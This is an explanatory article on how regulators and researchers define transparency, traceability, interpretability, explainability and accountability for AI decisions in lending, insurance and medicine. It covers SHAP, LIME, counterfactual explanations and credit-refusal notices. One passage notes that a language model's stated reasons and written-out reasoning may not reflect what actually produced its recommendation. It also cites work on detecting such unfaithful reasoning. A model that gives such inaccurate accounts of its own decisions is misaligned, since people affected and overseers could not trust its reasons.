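# Explainability, Accountability and Transparency of AI Decisions in Regulated Sectors

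## What transparency, traceability, interpretability, explainability and accountability mean

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets credit, insurance cover, medical care or welfare benefits. Many are models that learned statistical patterns from past cases. A lender, for instance, trains a model on the records of earlier borrowers to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Legislators, supervisors and standards bodies want these systems to be transparent, traceable, interpretable and explainable, and they want someone to be accountable for the results. The five words overlap in ordinary speech, and the bodies that write the rules disagree on how to distinguish them.

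### One refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application from a woman who earns £30,000 a year. A model scored the application below the bank's cut-off.

The applicant may first want to know whether software took part in the decision and what information it had about her. Both are questions of transparency, which is the extent to which information about a system, its use and its outputs is available to those who need it. The bank's supervisor will want different information, such as error rates and test results, which would be of little use to the applicant.

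Traceability is how far someone can use records to reconstruct the data, model version, steps and people behind a decision. For example, if a customer complains about a credit decision six months later, the bank has to establish which version of the model was running, what income figure it used, where that figure came from, and whether an employee looked at the score before the decision letter went out.

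Interpretability is a property of the model itself, the degree to which a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Some lenders use a scorecard that adds, say, 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment, so a clerk can work out anyone's score by hand. A deep neural network passes the same facts through many layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which interact in ways no clerk could follow. People often call such a model a black box. A plainer term is "opaque model", which covers any model whose workings people cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because the owner keeps them secret.

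The loan applicant probably cares most about why the bank refused her. Explainability is how far a person can be given the reasons for a particular output, whether or not anyone can follow the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), quotes a typical answer: the bank denied the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have offered one. An analyst could produce that explanation by re-running the model with different incomes until the result changed, without knowing how the model works internally.

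Finally, accountability is a relation in which someone must answer for a decision, such as a mistaken refusal, to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Only people and organisations can be accountable in this sense, because summoning or fining a model would achieve nothing, however interpretable it is. In AI policy, the usual candidates are the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

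These concepts matter more in regulated sectors and where the stakes are high. A sector is regulated when a public authority supervises the organisations in it and can demand information from them, forbid a practice or withdraw a licence. Banking, insurance and medicine fit that description, while public agencies mostly answer to courts, auditors and legislatures. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, provides a workable test for high stakes. It covers automated decisions that produce legal effects for a person or affect the person "similarly significantly". Refusing a mortgage or stopping a benefit meets that test, but sorting a bank's incoming email does not. Bank supervisors also worry about models whose errors would hurt the bank itself, such as the machine learning models some lenders want to use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses.

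### What accountability requires

Of the five terms, accountability has lost the most precision through popular use. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens calls it one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against". He was writing about European government rather than AI, but his definition of accountability has proved useful more widely because it is narrow enough to check against facts.

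On this account, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is whoever took the decision, here the bank. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions, challenge whether the information it has received is adequate, and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

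Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it does, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. But Bovens chose the word "consequences" because "sanctions" suggests fines or prison terms and would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people their money back. Consequences can also come through somebody else, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

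Publishing information is not enough to meet Bovens's definition of accountability. If the bank publishes a report on its website about how it governs its credit model, no specific forum has to scrutinise it, the bank does not have to reply to anyone who reads it, and there are no consequences if the report is poor. Bovens considers this kind of transparency an important prerequisite for accountability because it can give a forum information. Consulting customers before launching the model does not count as accountability either, because accountability in this sense concerns decisions that have already been made.

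In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The first is a term of praise for organisations that behave responsibly, and the second is an arrangement under which a forum can hold an organisation to account whether it behaves well or not. AI principles tend to drift towards the first sense. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), the OECD asks organisations to be accountable for the proper functioning of their AI systems and to keep those systems traceable so that they can respond to inquiry. The text does not identify who would inquire or what would happen to an organisation that gave a bad answer. A non-binding text can perhaps do no more, but a regulator who copied this wording into a rulebook would still have to specify the forum and the consequences.

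Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not distinguish it from responsibility. This complicates rules that have to work across the EU.

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, build on Bovens and argue that the other properties depend on accountability, because a requirement to be transparent or interpretable has little chance of working unless somebody can be held to account for failing to meet it. They would have regulators first settle who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. In the loan case, it is not obvious what the bank is accountable for. It might have to answer for the refusal, for a wrong figure in the applicant's file, for choosing that model, or for sending her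 a letter that gave no reasons, and each would call for different evidence.

### Where the official definitions conflict

Definitions of explainability and interpretability conflict most directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework as guidance for organisations and is now revising it. In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reverse the last two, using explainability to answer "why did the model produce this output?" and interpretability to answer how the model arrived at it. They note in a footnote that NIST takes the opposite view.

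NIST's explainability, a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system, is close to what the BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues calls interpretability. The two terms are not exactly reversed, though, because NIST ties interpretability to what an output means in light of the system's purpose. Telling a loan officer that a score of 540 signals a higher risk of default than the bank accepts would count towards it. The definitions still cause confusion in practice, because a bank that has to demonstrate "explainability" would describe the model's machinery to a reader who uses NIST's definition and explain individual refusals to a reader who uses the BIS paper's.

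The BIS ordering is more convenient for regulated decisions because it separates a model validator's demand to see how the model works from a customer's demand to know why the bank said no. It also shows a one-way relation between the two properties, since people who can follow a model can explain its outputs, but an explanation of an output does not show that anyone can follow the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor's verdict will often be "yes, to a certain extent".

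Financial regulators have not settled on one meaning either, partly because they have different audiences in mind. US agencies have defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, without mentioning an audience. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has also defined it as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority focuses on how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and the OECD focuses on the people affected by the decision. A technical chart might satisfy the Comptroller's definition without helping the applicant understand the decision.

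Sources also disagree about which term includes the others. In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, published ethics guidelines that treat transparency as the broadest term. According to PANELFIT, a project on data ethics guidance, the guidelines divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the datasets, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Explainability covers both the model and the related human decisions, including why the organisation deployed the system and how much the system shapes the organisation's decisions. On that reading, the bank should explain why it automated lending as well as what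 the model did.

British guidance uses the word in a similarly broad way. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute list six types of explanation, which Williams and colleagues reproduce. Only one, the "rationale" explanation, gives the reasons for the outcome. Another tells people who developed and manages the model and whom to contact for a human review, which they would need to know to hold the bank to account. The others cover the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact.

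The OECD's recommendation groups these concepts differently, with transparency and explainability in one principle and traceability in another. The first principle calls for plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision "where feasible and useful". According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology regulation, traceability used to belong with robustness, security and safety, and the OECD moved it to accountability in 2024. The move makes sense because a record of which model version produced a refusal may help an engineer fix a fault, but it also lets an outsider establish who did what. Williams and colleagues treat traceability as a matter of procedure. The other concepts concern what people must be told or be able to find out, while traceability concerns the records that would prove it.

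The post *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, published on the OECD's AI policy site but not on the OECD's behalf, reverses the expert group's hierarchy. It treats explainable AI as the broad concept, involving transparency, traceability, interpretability and accountability.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses "transparency" in several senses. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compares the Act with six other standards and guidelines. For high-risk systems, transparency is among the requirements meant to manage the system's risks, and the 2021 draft already called for instructions that set out a system's capabilities and limitations. For limited-risk systems, it means telling people that they are interacting with AI. For general-purpose models, which other companies build products on, it includes passing information to the manufacturer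 further down the chain. The loan applicant is not the reader of the instructions or of the information passed to manufacturers, and the limited-risk rule would tell her only that she had been talking to a chatbot. Someone who hears that the law requires transparency could easily expect something else.

Genovesi and colleagues scored all seven documents against a common list of criteria, with at least two people reading each one. They concluded that no two had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Nearly all included explanations of particular outputs, and all treated transparency as dependent on the audience, but they differed on who the audience was. Only four explicitly mentioned testing or auditing organisations, and only two, including the AI Act, dealt specifically with transparency towards regulators and public authorities. This gap is strange because transparency in these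 documents is meant to lead to accountability, and auditors and regulators are the forums to which organisations would answer. Genovesi and colleagues call the study a pilot, and many of their ratings were "unclear", so the counts are rough. But Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reached a similar result from a wider reading of EU, US and UK documents. They found no consensus on explainability or interpretability and warned that vague terms let organisations claim good conduct without changing much.

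In machine learning, Zachary Lipton's paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argued that "interpretability" names several different things, and sorted them into two groups. One is transparency, in the unusual sense that people can follow the model, whether by working through all of it in their heads, making sense of each part separately, or at least understanding the procedure that trained it. The other is post-hoc explanation, an account of an output produced after the fact, for instance in words, in pictures or by pointing to similar cases. Transparency is therefore a kind of interpretability in Lipton's taxonomy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that interpretability is not a straightforward concept, which seems fair.

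The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge in technical specification TS 6254 that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it does not distinguish this from interpretability in general. It reserves the term intrinsic interpretability for a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the model's structure is not enough, and a structure with millions of parameters usually does not qualify. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders. The 2022 definition required only that someone make the information available, whereas the 2025 text requires that someone communicate it, so publishing it where stakeholders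 cannot find it is less likely to be enough. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, lists the information that different stakeholders might need (ISO/IEC, 2025).

TS 6254 usefully distinguishes two kinds of black box. A closed box is a system that gives outsiders only its outputs, and an opaque box is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability. The simple scorecard from the loan example, if kept as a trade secret, is closed but not opaque. Disclosure is the remedy for a closed box, but it would do little to make a neural network interpretable.

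The other distinction is between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies causes that really affected the decision, while a justification gives grounds that would be sufficient for it, whether or not they played any part. Suppose the bank writes that the applicant's existing debts were too high, which would be reason enough to refuse her under its lending policy. If the model's output in fact depended on her postcode instead, the letter contains a justification but no rationale. ISO/IEC count the expression of either one as an explanation, provided people can understand it, so a bank could meet this definition with a reason that had no influence on the outcome. A faithfulness requirement would rule this out. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output, and most of the official definitions omit it.

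| | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | How the system reached a decision | Why it did, and what the output means to the user | What happened in the system | Not a separate characteristic |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Why the model produced an output | How the model works inside | A precondition for supervisors to assess a model | Not defined |
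| EU expert group | A part of transparency, covering human decisions too | Not a separate term | The umbrella term | A part of transparency |
| OECD | Shares a principle with transparency | Not a separate term | Meaningful information suited to the context | A part of accountability |
| ISO/IEC | An audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour | The same, except for "intrinsic" interpretability of a model | Appropriate information reaches stakeholders | No entry in TS 6254 |

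### How the properties come apart

The five properties do not always occur together. An organisation can have one in full and lack another, so confusing the terms is more than an editorial problem.

Suppose a bank logs every input to its neural network, the exact version of the model, the time, and the employee who approved the decision letter. An investigator can rerun a refused application and get the same refusal. The system is fully traceable, but the investigator still cannot say why the application was refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that there is no conclusive way to attribute such a network's output to combinations of inputs. With large language models, the kind behind chatbots, even rerunning the application may not reproduce the original answer, because these models generate each word partly at random. The bank would need to have stored the original output.

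Or the bank might publish its source code. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, counts access to source code as part of transparency. But the code that runs a neural network mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and what the model learned about borrowers is in those numbers, called parameters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the future behaviour of language models remains hard to assess even when their parameters are public. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors, quoted by Williams and colleagues, concluded that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It may be unnecessary because other techniques can test a system from outside.

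A decision can also be well explained without anyone being accountable for it. A bank might clearly tell a loan applicant that it refused her because her file shows an unpaid debt of £8,000. The explanation is true of the model, but the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. When she writes to the bank, it refers her to the company that supplied the model, which refers her to the company that supplied the data. That company replies that it doesn't make lending decisions. She has an explanation but, in Bovens's terms, no forum that can make any of the three respond. Arrangements involving several companies are common, and they weaken both responsibility for decisions and knowledge of how they are made. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms that responded had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because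 other companies had supplied the models.

Conversely, the owner of an opaque system can be made to pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the person responsible for a thing must compensate those it harms, and nobody has to prove carelessness. If a hospital uses an opaque model to set drug doses in a country that makes hospitals strictly liable for overdoses, a court can order it to compensate an injured patient without knowing how the model arrived at the dose. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to test the model thoroughly before using it. This is still a form of accountability because a forum, the court, passes judgement and consequences follow, though a purist might call it liability more than accountability because the hospital has almost no duty to explain or justify the dose.

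This imaginary hospital can be used to test NIST's claim, made without argument, that "Accountability presupposes transparency." The claim is true in one sense, because the patient cannot bring a case without discovering that a model set the dose and that the dose caused the injury. Readers may also take it to mean that accountability requires insight into the model's workings, but that does not follow. NIST can be read as making only the weaker claim, since its definition of transparency concerns the availability of information about a system and its outputs.

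Strict liability would work much less well for the refused loan, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas an overdose is visible. Where harm is hard to see from outside, a forum has to rely more on reasons and records, or on statistics about many decisions. The amount of transparency that accountability needs therefore depends on the kind of decision.

### What policymakers expect

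Williams and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind most of the policy documents as follows. If an automated system does harm, information about the system lets people find out what went wrong and who should answer for it. Knowing what went wrong helps prevent a repeat, and the prospect of having to answer for harm makes designers and operators more careful beforehand. Systems that do less harm deserve more trust, and people can then use them more effectively.

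Each of these three expected benefits depends on something that the definitions do not guarantee. For accountability, someone with power over the bank must receive the information and act on it. For trust, the information must help people tell good outputs from bad ones. NIST expects transparency to increase confidence in an AI system by promoting understanding, but confidence can rise in a system that does not deserve it. Hospitals and banks need appropriate reliance from their staff, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The third benefit is fewer biased or unexpected outcomes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors fears that models too complex to explain will let discrimination against customers go undetected, along with errors such as the systematic underpricing of risks. An explanation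 can be expected to reveal these problems only if it is accurate and somebody is looking for them.

People who want safeguards on these decisions disagree about which property to insist on. Some hold that an institution that refuses someone credit, care or a benefit owes that person its reasons, however well it has checked its model. Others would require models that people can read wherever the stakes are high, because an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model may misdescribe it. A more permissive group would accept an opaque model under safeguards if testing shows that it performs better, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean towards this view in their proposals for banks. Some doubt that explanations produce accountability at all, and would rely instead on records, independent audits and named people who must answer for the decisions.

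## How explanations of opaque models are produced

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which account for one decision and mainly serve customers, from global explanations, which account for how a model behaves across all cases. Global explanations mainly serve developers, regulators and the validators who check a model before and during its use.

In most of the methods below, an analyst runs the model many times on altered inputs and summarises how the output changes, without examining the model's inner workings. These methods are unnecessary for a model that people can read. In the British survey of financial firms mentioned earlier, the most widely used methods were feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by influence, and a technique called SHAP.

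### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a feature attribution method, so it gives each input a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 result on how players who win a sum together should divide it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the sum is the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for one person.

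Suppose the model that refused the loan applicant uses only her income and existing debt to predict the probability that she will default. The average prediction across all applicants is 0.20 and hers is 0.60, which leaves a gap of 0.40 to divide between income and debt. To divide it, the analyst also needs the prediction when only her income is known, 0.30, and the prediction when only her debt is known, 0.35.

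Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to get the 0.30, the analyst keeps her income, fills in debts from other applicants' files, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's definition strictly requires the debts of people who share her income. Using everybody's debts is a common shortcut that assumes income and debt are unrelated.

Each factor's contribution depends on which one the analyst reveals first. Suppose revealing a person's income first moves the prediction from 0.20 to 0.30, and revealing their debt then moves it to 0.60. In the other order, debt moves it from 0.20 to 0.35, and income then moves it to 0.60. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over the two orders.

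| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The two shares add up to 0.40. Income alone adds 0.10 and debt alone adds 0.15, so the remaining 0.15 comes from the combination of a low income with a high debt, and the averaging splits it equally. For any number of factors, the share of factor $i$ is

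$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the factors in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two factors, each fraction is one half.

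Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive division has all three of the following properties. The shares and the average sum to the actual prediction. A missing factor gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. A bank can use the theorem to defend its arithmetic, but it still has to decide what "not knowing" a factor means, and that decision affects the reasons customers receive.

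The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so twenty factors require more than a million predictions. In practice, software estimates the shares from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed generating thousands of altered copies of the case and running the opaque model on each. The method weights the copies by their closeness to the original and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

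$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of inputs. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the case $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

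Each $z$ is an altered copy of the original input, and $z'$ is the same copy in a form people can read, such as a list of the words in a document. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks.

For the loan applicant, the fitted model might show that each extra £1,000 of debt raises the predicted risk by 0.04 and each extra £1,000 of income lowers it by 0.02. These figures describe how the prediction changes when her debt or income moves slightly from its present level, whereas her SHAP values describe how her prediction came to differ from the average. Partly for this reason, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo preferred a Shapley method for credit refusals. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), they point out that a straight line fitted around a refused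 application may be a poor guide to an approved one that differs greatly from it.

LIME also suits staff who must judge a prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the patient.

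Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their Kernel SHAP software uses this method to estimate the values.

### Finding the nearest approved application

A counterfactual explanation leaves out shares and weights altogether. The statement that an applicant on £30,000 would have got the loan on £45,000 goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another score if those inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is the smallest that will do, so the explanation describes the nearest input that alters the decision. To find it, a computer solves

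$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered application, $y'$ is its target score, and $d$ is the distance between $x'$ and the real application $x$. The search gradually raises $\lambda$, the weight on reaching the target, until the score is close enough to $y'$.

Somebody has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest

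$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much factor $k$ typically varies between people. A change counts as large if few people differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes also favours answers that alter only one or two factors, which are easier to explain.

Suppose the applicant has debts of £12,000 and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.25. Either an income of £45,000 or debts of £4,000 would lower her predicted risk to 0.25. If the typical variation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 1.5 and the debt change 1.6. If the search finds nothing closer, the bank tells her, "You would have been offered the loan if your income had been £45,000." But if debts typically varied by £8,000, the debt change would have a distance of only 1.0, and the bank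 would tell her about her debts instead, even though the model is the same.

The search can also return values that make no sense. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a cruder distance measure, the search produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had an earlier grade average of −1.6. Scaling the changes fixed the problem with the grades, but they still had to restrict race to 0 or 1.

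Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may not be the most useful. Our applicant may find it easier to pay off £8,000 than to get a job that pays 50% more. These counterfactuals also treat the inputs as independent of one another. They describe what the model would have done with a different application form, but if she did change jobs, her length of employment would change too.

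### Describing the whole model

Validators can describe how a model behaves overall by applying a local method to many cases. They might compute SHAP values for thousands of past applicants and average the absolute values to see which factors the model relies on most. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select a small, varied set of cases whose LIME explanations together cover the model's important inputs, so that a person with limited time can review them.

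Other methods produce global explanations directly. In permutation importance, a validator shuffles one input, such as income, among the applicants and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. Validators also use plots that show how the prediction changes as one factor changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for each applicant. These can reveal a group of applicants whose predicted risk goes up as income rises, even if the average curve falls smoothly.

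*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) uses "global explanation" more broadly. The term covers anything from source code and training data, which a court might need after an accident, to an overview like a car's user manual.

### From shares to the reasons in a letter

The best-documented example of turning attributions into a letter to the applicant is credit refusal in the United States. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation. According to its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted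 against her. For example, the creditor may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

Nair and colleagues designed a procedure for producing these notices, and Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on it. The bank first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. For example, it groups card balance, credit limit and the percentage of the limit in use, because the third follows from the other two. The bank then chooses a reference, which is an application that the model would approve, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between its score and the applicant's among the factors. This variant, Baseline Shapley, takes the values of "unknown" factors from the reference instead of averaging over many people. With two factors, it needs four runs of the model: the applicant's file, the reference, and the two mixtures of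 them. The bank gives the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

The reference an applicant is compared with deserves more attention than it usually gets. Nair and colleagues discuss three options: excellent values for every factor, median values, or the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, which amounts to a counterfactual. The CFPB accepts comparisons with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the pass mark, because the denial letter should show the applicant where she fell short of approval.

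Even when applicants are compared only with people who narrowly passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason given in the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the leading reason was her late payments. When she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, it was her use of revolving credit.

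The averaging in the Shapley formula can also affect which reasons an applicant is given. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability that credit models often use. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. If the card balance was a clerical error, correcting it would lower the score by the full 4, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in other cases, so Shanklin and colleagues want lenders to justify their choice of method and do not conclude that the Shapley formula is wrong.

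The last step is to put the factors into words, which lenders can do by attaching a stock phrase to each one. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, which creditors should adapt if their own usual reasons are not listed. The reasons given to our applicant could be as short as "Amount of existing debt. Income." An insurer might also state how much each factor contributed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample sentence from the international insurance supervisors in which driving history accounts for 40% of the influence on a motor premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%.

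### When a language model writes the reasons

Some researchers propose replacing the stock phrases with text from a large language model, while a conventional model still makes the credit decision. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a customer who was refused credit and whose credit score of 580 had the largest negative SHAP value, −0.35. The language model's explanation to the customer is that this score was the most influential factor. The customer then asks about a higher income, and the reply is that at around 50,000 dollars the income factor might stop counting against the application. The SHAP values cannot support that reply, because they describe only the application as submitted. To answer the question, the bank would have to rerun the credit model with the higher income.

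To keep the prose close to the numbers, developers usually give the language model only a handful of top factors, forbid it to invent figures, and have it always choose the most probable next word, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). Supplying the ranking of factors is essential. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that when researchers left it out and had language models infer which factors mattered, the models' answers generally showed low agreement with SHAP or with the coefficients of a simpler model.

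The problem is harder when the language model itself makes the recommendation. Suppose an insurer uses a model to review a claim file, the model recommends rejection, and a claims handler asks why. The model generates its answer as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the file and its recommendation. This process does not ensure that the answer matches the computation that produced the recommendation. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can influence the result, because it becomes input for the text that follows, but it is also generated text and may omit something that affected the result.

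*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks a language model's stated reasons against SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers vary the fields of a loan application and record how the model's predicted probability of default changes. Each variation requires another computationally intensive run of the model, so they estimate the contributions with a method that needs less computation. The result shows which facts changed the prediction but not how the model used them. For a claim file of letters and medical reports, the analyst must also decide whether to treat words, sentences or whole documents as the inputs.

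Researchers can also look inside the model. In circuit tracing, they build an approximate copy of the network whose internal activity breaks down into many separate features, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes. In this graph, weighted arrows connect the words of the prompt to the candidate next words through the active features.

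Someone then has to work out what the features represent. For a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one would hope to find a group of features for Texas, the intermediate step. People used to do this grouping by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model instead, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 such prompts. *ADAG* (2026) also uses a language model to describe what each part of the graph does, so the final explanation is partly generated text.

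For a regulated firm in 2026, circuit tracing is a specialist's tool. It requires access to the model's internal values, which a bank normally doesn't have if it rents the model through a vendor's interface. It is also slow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one high-end chip for a simple question about a picture. At that rate, explaining a thousand loan refusals would take the chip about two weeks, and loan files are much longer than the test questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which observed in 2024 that firms generally lacked established methods for explaining what generative AI produces.

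Because readers need different things from an explanation, the table matches each method to the people it suits best.

| Method | Question answered | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for one case | How much did each factor move this prediction away from the average? | Front-line user, validator |
| LIME | Which factors raise or lower the prediction close to this case? | Front-line user, validator |
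| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have led to a different decision? | Customer |
| Notice of principal reasons | Which factors counted most against this application? | Customer |
| Feature importance and plots | Which factors does the model rely on overall, and in which direction? | Validator, supervisor |
| Language model's own stated reasons | What grounds does the model give when someone asks? | Front-line user, as a claim to check |
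| SHAP applied to a language model | Which facts in the file moved the output? | Validator |
| Circuit tracing | Which internal steps contributed to this output? | Validator with specialist skills and access to the model |

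## The view that people are owed reasons

Those who think a bank owes people reasons argue that what the applicant on £30,000 can sensibly do about a refusal depends on why the bank refused her. If its credit model counted a debt that belongs to someone else, she can ask the bank to correct her file. If the model relied on her postcode, she may have grounds for a complaint. If her income really was too low, she can borrow less or wait until she earns more. A bank that has tested its model thoroughly may see no need to explain individual refusals, because applicants as a group are already better off if the model makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers did. Those who think the bank owes reasons reply that the applicant still has to deal with her own refusal, and without the reason she has to guess which of these steps to take.

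### The moral case

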